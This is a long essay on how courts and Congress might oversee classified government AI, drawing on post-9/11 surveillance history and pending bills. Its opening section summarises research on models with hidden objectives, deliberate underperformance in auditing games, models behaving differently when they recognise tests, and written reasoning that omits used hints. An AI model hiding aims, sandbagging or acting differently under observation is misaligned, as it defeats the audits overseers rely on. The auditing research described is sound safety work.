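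It is much harder to find out whether a model has an aim that its makers have not disclosed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to give whatever answers an automatic grader would score highly, even when users would be worse off. Four teams then investigated the model without being told of this aim. The three teams that had the weights and training data discovered it, but the fourth, which could only question the model as a customer would, did not. The experiment suggests that an expert should ask for more than the chance to question a model, but four teams and one model are too few to show how often such an investigation would succeed.

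A larger experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), produced less encouraging results. The researchers planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in 56 models. An AI investigator could make up to ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58% with the best extra tool. Tools that inspected the models' internal activity did worse than the best tools for asking questions.

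This does not flatly contradict the earlier result, because the investigator was a small, cheap model and lacked the training data that Marks's successful teams had. If access to the data explains the difference, a judge who had to choose between the data and the weights should perhaps order the agency to produce the data first. But if the model was trained on intelligence reports, the data may be what the agency is least willing to show.

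An expert can also judge a sound model to be faulty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. One group prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. Another group had 160 hours of staff time to identify those two. It found one, missed the other and wrongly flagged the remaining three models. With another 80 hours and stronger methods, it judged two of the five correctly, slightly worse than the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin. The first group was trying to deceive the second, so an ordinary faulty model might be easier to assess, but a hostile developer might also try to deceive an examiner.

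The wording of a question can also produce false findings, much as a leading question can with a witness. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models were told not to deny having goals. An auditor reading their answers then rarely cleared a model that had no hidden quirk.

Federal judges deciding whether to admit scientific evidence are supposed to consider a method's known error rate. An expert could estimate that rate for a test of whether a model treats people unequally. Nobody can yet give a reliable error rate for tests that look for hidden aims, except in models where researchers planted the aims themselves, so a careful judge might refuse to rely on such a test's findings alone.

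Taylor and his colleagues note that frontier models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Good behaviour in front of a court's expert would therefore be weaker evidence than logs of the model's work for ordinary users. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might help an expert notice when a model has recognised a test. But OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

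### Explanations or records

Ashley Deeks argued in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that judges should ask for explanations of algorithms that affect the cases before them. She expected the right kind of explanation to vary from case to case. A defendant might want to know what would have changed his result, while a judge reviewing a policy might want to know which factors generally carry the most weight. She thought that if judges kept asking, their rulings would gradually show developers what sort of explanation the law requires. Without that pressure, companies and agencies would have less reason to build systems that anyone can explain.

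The opposing view is that judges should concentrate on how officials chose, tested and used the system. Courts already treat human decision-makers in roughly this way. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the agriculture secretary about how he reached a decision. Judges normally review the reasons an official gave and the evidence he had.

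*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, is a technical version of this view. They argue that seeing a program's code is neither necessary nor always sufficient to establish that an agency followed its own rules. An agency could instead publish a digital fingerprint of a model before using it. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but if the agency later gave a judge a different version, the fingerprints would not match. A match would prove which model the agency had used, but not that the model was any good.

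Since Deeks wrote, language models have made explanations easy to get, but a model asked why it flagged a traveller may give a fluent answer that has little to do with the cause. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints into test questions and looked for cases in which a model had used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only about a quarter of those cases. A human witness who invents a reason risks prosecution for perjury, and lawyers can test his account by asking about other occasions on which he acted differently. An expert can test a model's explanation in a similar way, by changing the fact it named and seeing whether the answer changes.

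The records are the better place to start for most questions a court has to decide, because they are quicker to read and their meaning is less open to dispute. They are not always accurate, as the NSA's mistaken description of its alert list showed, so an expert should also run the system on some known cases.

Deeks's argument is strongest when the model's answer is the government's main reason for acting against someone. If officers detained the traveller only because of her score, the judge could not tell whether they had good grounds from records showing that they followed every procedure. The judge could then ask what had raised the score and have an expert check the reply. If nobody could say, the judge could follow Smith's example and refuse to let the score justify the detention.

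## What exposure and court rulings changed, and how long it took

Even a judge who can examine a classified model may do so years after officials relied on it. Four American programmes that began in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 give some idea of the likely delay. In the table, the first binding change is the first court order, ruling or statute after publication that officials had to obey. The main change is the step that ended the programme or changed the basis on which it operated.

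| Programme | Began | Became public | First binding change | Main change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrantless wiretapping | October 2001 | December 2005, after 50 months | January 2007, 13 months after publication: secret court orders replace the president's | July 2008, 31 months after publication: new statute | Legalised; most of it continued |
| Bulk phone records | October 2001 | June 2013, after 140 months | February 2014, 8 months after publication: a judge must approve searches | November 2015, 30 months after publication: bulk collection stops | Narrowed, then ended in 2019 |
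| Total Information Awareness | January 2002 | November 2002, after 10 months | February 2003, 3 months after publication: Congress restricts its use on Americans | September 2003, 11 months after publication: Congress cuts the funding | Parts moved out of sight |
| CIA secret prisons | March 2002 | November 2005, after 43 months | June 2006, 8 months after publication: Supreme Court ruling on the treatment of prisoners | September 2006, 10 months after publication: the CIA empties the prisons | Ended; formally closed in 2009 |

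Publication took between 10 months and almost 12 years, and the main change followed 10 to 31 months later. In every case except Total Information Awareness, it took longer to discover the programme than to change it. The real delays are probably longer, because the table cannot include programmes that are still secret.

### Wiretapping without warrants

In October 2001 President Bush let the NSA intercept calls and emails between people in the United States and people abroad without the court orders that a 1978 law required. His administration had considered asking Congress to change the law but expected it to refuse, according to Glennon's *National Security and Double Government* (2014). Bush relied on his powers as commander-in-chief instead.

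Government lawyers forced a change before the press did. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to approve the programme's bulk collection of internet records, and Bush suspended it. Jack Goldsmith, who then ran the department's legal advice office, had concluded that the collection was unlawful. But officials asked the FISC's chief judge to approve the same collection, and she did so four months later. According to Glennon, the court's other judges apparently did not know.

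The *New York Times* had the story before the presidential election of November 2004 but held it at the administration's request, so voters chose a president without knowing about the wiretapping. The paper published the story in December 2005, shortly before a book by one of its reporters would have revealed the programme. The editors' decision to wait accounts for more than a year of the 50 months.

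In August 2006 a federal judge in Detroit ruled the programme illegal, but an appeals court overturned her decision the next year because the plaintiffs lacked standing. By then the administration had obtained FISC orders for the surveillance. Congress passed a temporary law in 2007 and a longer-lasting one in July 2008. The 2008 law allowed a wider range of targets than Bush's secret programme, which was aimed at al-Qaeda and its allies. It covered foreigners abroad who might have foreign intelligence of many kinds. But it also required the agencies to undergo yearly review by the FISC and to get a court order to target an American abroad.

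The law also protected the telephone companies that had helped. About 40 lawsuits against them were pending, and judges had to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that officials had told the company the programme was lawful. Congress ordered an investigation by the agencies' inspectors general, who reported in July 2009. *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), from Nancy Pelosi's office, quotes a newspaper summary of their findings that officials had given the programme too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear. The full report stayed classified until the *Times* sued for it. *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Partially Declassified Version*, from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, attributes the 2015 release to that lawsuit.

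### Phone records

Bulk collection of phone records began under the same presidential order in October 2001. *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that phone companies were giving the NSA the records of tens of millions of Americans. Two companies denied it, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that they had taken part. The FISC secretly approved the collection in May 2006, and it had continued for another seven years when Snowden leaked a court order that proved it existed. If the *USA Today* story counts as exposure, the programme was hidden for 55 months rather than 140, but the story had much less effect than the leak because officials did not have to confirm it.

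In July 2013, seven weeks after Snowden's first disclosure, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 205 against stopping the collection. Glennon recounts that NSA officials had called the programme the main tool in stopping dozens of plots, then conceded that this was true of only one. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog within the executive branch whose members could read the classified files, published its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* in 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Three of its five members also concluded that the programme lacked an adequate basis in law.

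In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York agreed that the statute had never authorised bulk collection. The judges did not order the NSA to stop, because the statute was due to expire within weeks and Congress was debating a replacement. That deadline probably mattered as much as the ruling. Congress passed the new law on 2 June, and bulk collection stopped at the end of November.

Under the replacement, the phone companies kept the records and the NSA asked for those connected to particular suspects. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the agency still received 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018. POGO's *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance* points out that there were only 11 new targets in 2018, though orders from late 2017 may have added to that year's total.

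The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board calculated that the replacement cost more than $100 million over three years. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail*, writes that the NSA produced 15 intelligence reports using the records. Only two contained information the FBI could not have obtained elsewhere, at a cost of about $50 million each, and one of those led to an investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 after repeated errors in the data, and Congress let the legal authority lapse in March 2020.

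### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness was a Pentagon research project to find signs of terrorist plots by searching government databases and Americans' personal records. John Poindexter, a retired admiral and President Reagan's former national security adviser, ran it. It was the least secret of the four programmes because it had a public website, according to TeachPrivacy. Few people noticed it until the *New York Times* described it in November 2002. Within three months Congress barred the Pentagon from using it on Americans without permission, and in September 2003 Congress cut off the programme's funding.

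Some of the work on Total Information Awareness (TIA) continued. National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) reported in February that the research had moved to a group that built technology mainly for the NSA. According to Schneier's *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (2006), the system meant to tie the project's tools together became "Basketball", and another part, designed to help analysts anticipate attacks, became "Topsail". *TIA Reboots* (2006) quotes a separate *Newsweek* report, based on two officials, that the project's core had survived as Topsail. When Senator Ron Wyden asked intelligence chiefs that February whether they had taken over Poindexter's projects, Michael Hayden, the NSA's former director, offered to answer in a closed session.

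Congress had approved at least part of the transfer, so officials were not simply defying it. The 2003 law exempted counterterrorism tools described in a classified annex, as long as agencies used them for foreign intelligence. Most voters, however, could not have known what Congress had approved. Research on protecting people's privacy, which had been part of the original project, apparently did not continue.

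A classified AI project that becomes embarrassing may be most likely to continue under a new name somewhere else, because software is easy to rename and move, and a model's weights are even easier. Outsiders took 29 months to learn what had happened to Poindexter's research, almost three times as long as the original project had remained obscure.

### The secret prisons

President Bush authorised the CIA to detain prisoners in secret abroad six days after the September 2001 attacks, according to The Intercept's *Map of CIA Black Sites* (2014). The CIA's first important prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, arrived in Thailand in spring 2002. Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* revealed the network of prisons on 2 November 2005 and won a Pulitzer Prize for her reporting.

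The quickest reaction came from other governments. Soon after the article appeared, one host country demanded that the CIA close its prison, according to the Senate intelligence committee's later report. RFE/RL notes that two countries also made formal diplomatic protests. In December Congress banned cruel treatment of prisoners anywhere in the world, but the Senate had voted for the ban before Priest's story, so the ban does not count as a response to it.

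In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that the basic protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. A Guantánamo Bay prisoner had brought the case to challenge his military trial, but the ruling also exposed CIA interrogators to possible prosecution. In September President Bush admitted that the CIA's secret prisons existed and moved the remaining 14 prisoners to Guantánamo. He kept the power to use the prisons again, and the CIA held two more people before President Obama ordered the sites closed in January 2009.

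*The boom and bust of the CIA's secret torture sites* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2015) reports that the CIA held at least 119 people. So it had held at least 117 of them by the time Bush emptied the prisons. The Senate committee did not publish their names until December 2014, nine years after Priest's article.

### Did outsiders constrain the presidency?

Goldsmith left government in 2004 and became a professor at Harvard Law School. In *Power and Constraint*, Goldsmith (2012) argued that presidents after 2001 had been unusually powerful but also unusually accountable. Reporters exposed their secrets, judges gave up their usual wartime deference, and government lawyers, inspectors general and campaign groups challenged almost everything. In *Obama*, an essay setting out the book's argument, he writes that these people had "vetted, altered, and blessed" nearly all of Bush's counterterrorism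 programme by the time Obama took office. He thinks this is the main reason Obama kept so much of it. Harvard Law School's *A Harmonious System of Mutual Frustration* records that he predicted this continuity in spring 2008, before the election. He also acknowledges drawbacks, including harmful leaks and slow decisions.

Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University, started from the same continuity but reached almost the opposite conclusion. He argued that several hundred officials who run the military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies make most national security policy and stay on when presidents change. These officials have good reasons to keep existing programmes going, though they have not plotted to take power. The president, Congress and the courts mostly give the public the impression that someone is in control. Glennon did not expect the press to make up for this,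 because reporters depend on officials for access, investigations are expensive, and readers cannot complain about a story that never appears. He also thought that outside checks are weak when the courts and Congress are weak, since they decide how much protection reporters and whistleblowers get.

Each theory predicts that Obama would keep most of Bush's policies, so the fact that he did cannot settle the dispute. A more useful question is whether outsiders made officials give up something they wanted.

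The history of the secret prisons supports Goldsmith's view. Officials lost an entire programme, and even Glennon treats the end of torture as an exception to his theory. Total Information Awareness supports Glennon's view, although Congress had more say over what survived than his account suggests. The wiretapping partly supports both. The agencies kept most of their power and the companies escaped liability, but the yearly review let the FISC rewrite the rules for the NSA's cable-tapping in 2011.

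The phone records programme is a problem for both Goldsmith's and Glennon's arguments. When Goldsmith's book came out, the NSA had been collecting the records for more than ten years. The public had been unable to examine the programme, and the FISC had first approved it based on a false description. That is a serious gap in a system he described as so effective. Glennon wrote in January 2014 that reforms were unlikely to succeed, yet bulk collection of the records ended less than two years later. He could fairly answer that officials had lost a programme of little value.

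Reviewers have criticised both books. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* calls his theory "only partly correct" and points out that the White House led major policy changes on Iran, Israel and Cuba. Azmy, in *An insufficiently accountable presidency*, questions how much the groups Goldsmith praises can do. The four programmes suggest that outsiders can often change the legal basis and limits of a secret activity, but seldom end it while officials still consider it valuable.

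### How this compares with the pace of AI

Training a frontier model from scratch typically takes a few months. Meta's paper on Llama 3, for example, describes a 54-day period in the training of its largest model. If each run takes three months, a developer could complete 14 consecutive runs in the 43 months before Priest exposed the CIA prisons. Adapting an existing model can take only hours.

Models also lose their lead quickly. GPT-4 stayed ahead for about a year after its release in March 2023, but in November and December 2025 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released new flagship models in a span of little more than three weeks. Classified networks change more slowly. The Pentagon reportedly took about 18 months from first using Claude Gov to moving most of its classified systems off Anthropic's models. If reporters had needed 43 months to discover Claude Gov, most of those systems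 would have stopped using it about two years before the discovery.

The record on military AI so far is better than that. Reporters revealed Google's role in Project Maven within a year of the project's launch, and the use of Claude in the Venezuela raid about a month after the raid. They wrote about classified training apparently before any had begun. This may be because large commercial suppliers have many employees and talk to many reporters. But the reporters revealed little about what the models did.

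Courts can also move faster than they did in these four cases. Anthropic won its first injunction less than a month after Trump and Hegseth announced their orders, but it knew about the orders from the first day.

An agency's rules usually last longer than its models. If government lawyers wrote a memorandum allowing a model to search Americans' messages, officials would probably apply it to later models too. A judge who struck the memorandum down four years later would be too late for the first few models but could still stop the current one. So reporters and plaintiffs who have to choose may do better to look for the legal opinion, the contract or the source of the data than for details of one model.

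### What can still change, and what cannot

Late exposure is most useful to people whom a programme has not yet affected. The 2015 law ended bulk collection for every phone customer. A late ruling can do much less for someone who has already been prosecuted. In 2020 an appeals court in California found that the NSA had illegally collected the phone records of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver whose case officials had presented as the programme's success story. The court still upheld his conviction for sending money to a Somali militant group, because it found that the illegal collection had not tainted the evidence at his trial.

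Officials and companies may also be held legally responsible for what they did, unless Congress protects them. In 2006 Congress retroactively narrowed the law on war crimes, which reduced the legal risk to CIA interrogators, and in 2008 it shielded the phone companies. The Justice Department ended its investigation of the CIA's treatment of prisoners in 2012 without charging anyone. In 2017, two psychologists who had designed the agency's interrogation methods settled a lawsuit brought by two former prisoners and the family of a third who had died. By then the Senate's report had made much of the evidence public, so the case avoided the secrecy objections that had defeated the lawsuit over CIA flights.

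The effect on future conduct is harder to measure. An official who expects the press to expose a programme has reason to get a proper legal opinion first, and a company has reason to insist on a court order. Qwest, a telephone company, reportedly refused to hand over its customers' records without one. But the companies that cooperated later received immunity, so a cautious AI supplier might decide it is safer to help and leave the legal questions to Congress.

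No later ruling can give back the years someone spent in a secret prison, or bring back a person killed in an air strike that relied on a model's mistake. With AI, a court could at least order an agency to delete a model trained on data it had no right to use. Outside national security, the Federal Trade Commission did something similar in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. After four years, though, there might be copies of a classified model on several networks, and engineers might have used its answers to train its successors. The agency would have to find all the copies and successors before it could fully comply, and the judge would have to rely largely on the agency to say whether it had.

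## Proposals for reaching classified AI

A court order to delete a classified model may come too late to matter, so most reformers want someone outside the agency to see a programme while it is still running. Two hypothetical programmes can help test their proposals.

In one scenario, the president sends an AI company a secret order under the Defense Production Act. The company must further train its best model on intercepted messages and battlefield reports, in a guarded data centre, and tell nobody. About 60 of its engineers have the necessary clearances, the work takes six weeks, and the government pays well. In another scenario, an intelligence agency uses a finished model already running on its classified network to read citizens' emails and call records. The model scores each person on how likely they are to be helping a foreign power. A dozen analysts see the scores and pass the highest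 ones to the FBI.

The company knows about the training order and could sue, but has little reason to. Neither the citizens nor the model's maker knows about the scoring, which would give the citizens good reason to sue.

### AI laws that stop at national security

A European government could run either programme outside the EU's AI Act of 2024. The act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. If the police used the same scoring system for ordinary crime, the act would cover that use. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, also from 2024, excludes national defence and does not require governments to apply it when they are protecting national security.

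American rules have similar gaps. President Biden's 2023 order on AI excluded "national security systems", which the Brennan Center says cover all intelligence activities and classified systems. The Trump administration's rules on how agencies buy AI also exclude the intelligence agencies, according to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0 Era Requirements for AI Use and Procurement* (2025). Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* says such exemptions can leave people without the notice they need to challenge a decision in court. Losing that notice would matter most to the citizens in the scoring programme.

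State laws are unlikely to provide oversight of classified AI, because the Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government's operations. A state could make a developer hire an outside auditor, but the auditor would need a federal clearance to examine a classified version of a model. California's legislators removed a requirement for yearly outside audits from SB 53 before passing it. No state audit law appears to cover classified work.

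### What Deeks recommends

Ashley Deeks proposes a statute on high-risk national security AI, modelled partly on the law on covert action. That law requires the president to approve each covert operation in a written finding and normally to tell the intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight congressional leaders. Deeks would also ban AI from nuclear command and control and set up a joint congressional committee on AI. This committee would have a permanent staff, according to her outline in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. Handrinos reports that she favours procedures because politicians can usually agree on them more easily than on what the military may do.

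Patel asks what Congress would receive. The covert action law assumes separate, identifiable operations, but a military AI system may run in the background all day and produce a huge number of results. This objection is strong for the scoring programme. If the president signed a finding when the scoring began, Congress might never learn that the agency had later added bank records. The statute would have to list the changes that require a new notice, such as a new source of data or a new use for the scores. The training programme fits Deeks's model better because it has a start date, a budget and a defined set of data.

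Even a well-informed committee may keep quiet. The intelligence committees knew about the bulk collection of phone records for years before Snowden exposed it, and Congress renewed the underlying law in 2010 and 2011.

Deeks also suggests an expert board like the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members had access to the classified files on the phone records programme. Patel supports the idea but says the existing board would need far more resources and a wider mission. EPIC, the privacy group that sued the government's AI commission, wants oversight bodies to have enough technical skill to review how intelligence agencies train their models. Such a board could examine both imagined programmes without waiting for a lawsuit, but its independence would depend on the president. In January 2025 President Trump removed the existing board's three Democratic members, leaving it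 without a quorum.

Deeks hopes that technology companies and foreign allies will sometimes restrain the executive as well. Patel doubts that companies will, since they are pressing the government to use more AI. Deeks has also become more pessimistic about the companies, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*. An ally could refuse to let the United States train a model on intelligence it had shared, but would have little influence over an agency that was scoring Americans.

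### The bills before Congress

Several bills from 2026 would turn parts of this programme into law. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to assign risk scores to Americans inside the United States. It makes exceptions for cyber defence, for people who consent, and for counterintelligence work on a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the department. The counterintelligence exception would be hard to use to justify scoring everybody, because it requires a specific threat. The ban would cover the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, but not the FBI or the CIA.

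Gillibrand's bill would do less about the training programme. A senior official would have to approve high-consequence uses in writing after testing and legal review, and the armed services committees would get 15 days' notice. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could notify them up to 48 hours afterwards instead. But these duties would apply only once the military puts a system into operation. During training, the company would have to report incidents such as stolen weights or poisoned data to the under secretary for research and engineering, a senior official in the department it was working for.

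Gillibrand introduced a second bill, focused on large suppliers, with the Republican Jim Banks on 29 September. Its title is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). It covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

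The companies would report how they vet staff, who can access the weights, and any past cases of a model evading its safeguards or acting without instructions, and confirm at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a material weakness or worrying behaviour. The defence secretary would have a week to inform the armed services committees after a report of an acute risk, and 180 days to write the detailed rules. The bill was still before the Senate Armed Services Committee in mid-October.

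The Banks–Gillibrand bill would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers, but outsiders would learn very little about the Pentagon. In the training programme, the committees might learn of the project if somebody stole the weights. In the scoring programme, the supplier would have nothing to report, because the model would be working as its user intended. Stricter insider-threat rules might also catch an engineer gathering evidence of wrongdoing.

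Senator Adam Schiff's bill on surveillance data suits the scoring programme better. According to the bill tracker PRIA's *A bill to require a report on the use of artificial intelligence*, officials would have to notify the FISC's presiding judge and four congressional committees before giving an AI system access to raw data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. They would also have to publish an unclassified report on existing uses, covering each system's testing and training data. The bill could also apply to the training programme if the intercepted messages were collected under the act. It would not apply to data bought from brokers or to the many foreign messages that agencies intercept outside the act. PRIA lists no cosponsors.

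The House's annual defence bill includes a more modest proposal, a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says the draft included protected disclosures but left other details vague. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House approved the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version.

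### A court with its own engineers

Congress could also require a judge's approval before an agency used AI for certain purposes. Nobody seems to have published a full design for a court to do this, but senators discussed a similar idea for drones in 2013, when Angus King suggested a secret court to review plans to kill American terrorism suspects abroad. James Robertson, a retired judge who had served on the FISC, objected in the *Washington Post* that judges settle disputes between parties and should not approve military killings in advance.

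Supporters of the FISC answer this objection by comparing its orders to search warrants, which judges have long issued after hearing only one side. The comparison works fairly well for the scoring programme, since reading someone's email is a kind of search. Training a model is not a search, although agents may have searched someone to get the data. A judge might therefore have clear authority over the data but not over the decision to train.

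Patel would give the FISC a larger role. Deeks expects its judges to ask about a model's training data and error rates when the government wants to monitor an individual. Patel is not sure they would, and suggests that Congress require the government to supply the information. She also wants the court to examine AI during its yearly review of section 702 surveillance.

Technical staff with clearances would make these reviews much more useful. In the scoring programme, they could run the records of people known to be harmless through the model and count how many it flagged. They could check every few months whether the agency had changed the model or its data. Engineers with that access might have found the NSA's alert list much sooner.

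The staff could also work with a permanent advocate who argues against the government. Chin (2021), in *Introducing Independence to the FISC*, proposes a special advocate for the court and audits of applications that judges have already approved. Chin also considers the objections that these changes would slow the court down and make officials less willing to help it. The second objection is serious because the FISC learned of several past violations from the government itself. But judges whose own staff could inspect a system would depend less on such admissions.

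A greater danger may be that the court approves too much. Officials could then call the scoring programme lawful because a judge had seen it, as they did with the bulk collection of phone records.

### Letting suppliers challenge secret orders

A company that receives a secret training order could probably already ask a court to hear its case under seal, but Congress could make this much easier. One model is the rules for the FBI's national security letters, the kind of demand that Nicholas Merrill fought. Since 2015, a company that objects to the gag in such a letter has only had to tell the government, which must then ask a judge within 30 days to keep the gag in place. Congress could apply the same rule to secret orders under the Defense Production Act, and also suspend the order itself until the judge rules.

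Suppliers may not use a right to challenge secret orders. In August 2013 Claire Eagan, a FISC judge, noted that no company had ever challenged an order for bulk phone records, although the law allowed it. The court had been issuing these orders for seven years. Congress could avoid relying on suppliers by requiring a judge to review every secret training order and a special advocate to argue against it.

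The statute would also need to set a consequence for skipping a step. The D.C. Circuit excused any such lapse in Anthropic's case as harmless. Courts would find it harder to excuse a missed review if the statute made unreviewed orders expire after 30 days.

None of this would help the citizens in the scoring programme. Their government already has the model, so the supplier has no new order to challenge.

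### Letting cleared staff go to a judge

An analyst in the scoring programme could take her concerns to an inspector general or, through a controlled procedure, to Congress. Two Senate bills would improve these routes. Schiff's HALO Act would create confidential and anonymous channels for reporting misuse of military AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a smaller change, a seven-day deadline for the inspector general to tell a whistleblower how to contact the intelligence committees securely after she says she intends to do so. The deadline would prevent officials from stalling her by withholding instructions.

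Congress could also let an employee of a classified AI programme write directly to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) if the programme used data that the court supervises. The court already has secure offices and can order the government to answer. An engineer training a model might recognise messages that a judge had ordered the NSA to delete, and a two-page statement from her could be enough for the judge to demand an explanation.

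The judge would have no investigators to check the whistleblower's account, which might be mistaken because she saw only part of the project. Anonymity would also give her little protection if only a dozen people knew about the scoring. But the existing routes depend on officials the president can dismiss. President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. At the panel on Deeks's book, the Georgetown law professor Martin Lederman said that intelligence staff now had to give the president "the intel he wants or be fired".

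### Records that officials cannot secretly change

A judge who reviews a programme long after the fact needs its records to have been kept. The CIA videotaped some of its interrogations in 2002 and destroyed 92 tapes in November 2005, days after Dana Priest revealed its secret prisons. The public did not learn of the destruction until December 2007, and prosecutors charged nobody over it.

Gillibrand's bill would make the Pentagon keep logs good enough for a later investigation before it put a high-consequence system into operation. The HALO Act would require records of how commanders chose targets with AI weapons. Neither requirement would by itself stop an official from altering a log, but a fairly simple technique can reveal alterations.

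At the end of each day, a computer combines that day's log with the previous day's digital fingerprint and calculates a new one:

F(today) = H(log(today), F(yesterday))

H is the hash function, the calculation that produces the fingerprint. The agency sends each day's fingerprint to a court. If an official later edits an entry from March, every fingerprint from that entry's date onwards will stop matching the court's copy. If the agency deletes the log, the court will still know that it existed.

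In the training programme, the log would list the data, the computers and each saved version of the model. In the scoring programme, it would record each score, when the model produced it and who opened it. Ten million scores a day at 200 bytes each would take up about 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk.

Fingerprints cannot prove that a log was complete or true in the first place. Officials could run a second copy of the model without logging it. Preventing this would require inspections or cleared staff willing to report it.

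The records could also harm the people they are meant to protect, because a spy or a later government could exploit a permanent list of citizens' scores. The FISC faced this conflict in March 2014, when Judge Reggie Walton refused to let the NSA keep old phone records as evidence for lawsuits because the rules required deletion after five years. He changed his mind within days, after a judge in California ordered the government to preserve them. An agency could reduce the danger by replacing names with codes and giving a court the key.

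### Publishing the law without the operation

Deeks calls for "radical transparency" about how the government means to use national security AI. Her example is the Pentagon's public directive on autonomous weapons. Patel worries that such explanations will be boilerplate. She wants agencies to publish unclassified summaries of the yearly lists of high-impact AI systems that a 2024 presidential memorandum required them to compile. She also wants Congress to require a declassification review of important FISC opinions on AI.

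Publishing legal opinions may be more valuable than publishing lists, since the opinions outlast individual models. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, complains that AI is expanding a surveillance system that already rests on mostly classified interpretations of the law. The government can publish such an interpretation without revealing an operation. In June 2014, for example, a court made it release much of the memorandum that justified killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American member of al-Qaeda, with a drone. Officials had removed the operational facts from the released version.

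Publishing an opinion on whether the Defense Production Act allows forced retraining would let companies and members of Congress contest the argument before the next order. Publication might suggest that officials had sent an order, but would not reveal who received it or what it required. In the scoring programme, an opinion that allowed the agency to score every message it held might help some citizens establish standing. Publishing that opinion could also show foreign spies which messages the agency may read, and they might then avoid those channels. A duty to publish also needs a penalty for delay, as the FISC's overdue opinion of March 2026 shows.

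### The case against wider access

Everyone who learns a secret might reveal it. In the scoring programme, a court with ten people would raise the number who know from 12 to 22. At the higher of Grimes's two estimated leak rates, the chance of exposure within five years would rise from about 1.5% to 2.7%. That is still low, but the formula doesn't account for hackers, who have broken into the federal courts' ordinary filing system in attacks that became public in 2021 and 2025. A court for AI would need computers as secure as the agency's own.

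Delay would matter most in a war. Deeks herself says that the United States and its allies will "need speed" against cyberattacks that move faster than people can respond. A judge could not approve each response but could approve the rules beforehand. In an emergency, the attorney general can already start surveillance and apply to the FISC within seven days. A similar rule would let the six-week training programme begin at once, while a judge reviewed the order during the first week. But if several bodies each took a month for their review, the model could be out of date before soldiers received it.

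Judges also know much less than an agency's specialists about intelligence and AI, and could forbid something useful because they misunderstood it. But *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's extract from Deeks's book, says that some officials and government lawyers lack technical knowledge too. Someone without that knowledge may therefore approve the programme whether or not a judge reviews it. Hiring engineers to advise the courts would help, if the courts could compete with the salaries that AI companies pay.

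The hardest objection to answer is that China and Russia have no independent courts that could stop a military AI project. If an American judge delays a system that would have stopped an attack, people may die because of a rule that binds only one side. This is a good reason to keep reviews of weapons and cyber defence short, but it does little to justify exempting the scoring programme, because the United States gains no obvious military advantage by watching its own citizens as closely as a rival watches its own.

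At the panel on Deeks's book, Alan Rozenshtein warned that AI could let the executive branch act much faster than Congress and the courts can react. Deeks expects Congress to keep taking small steps unless a major crisis forces it to do more.
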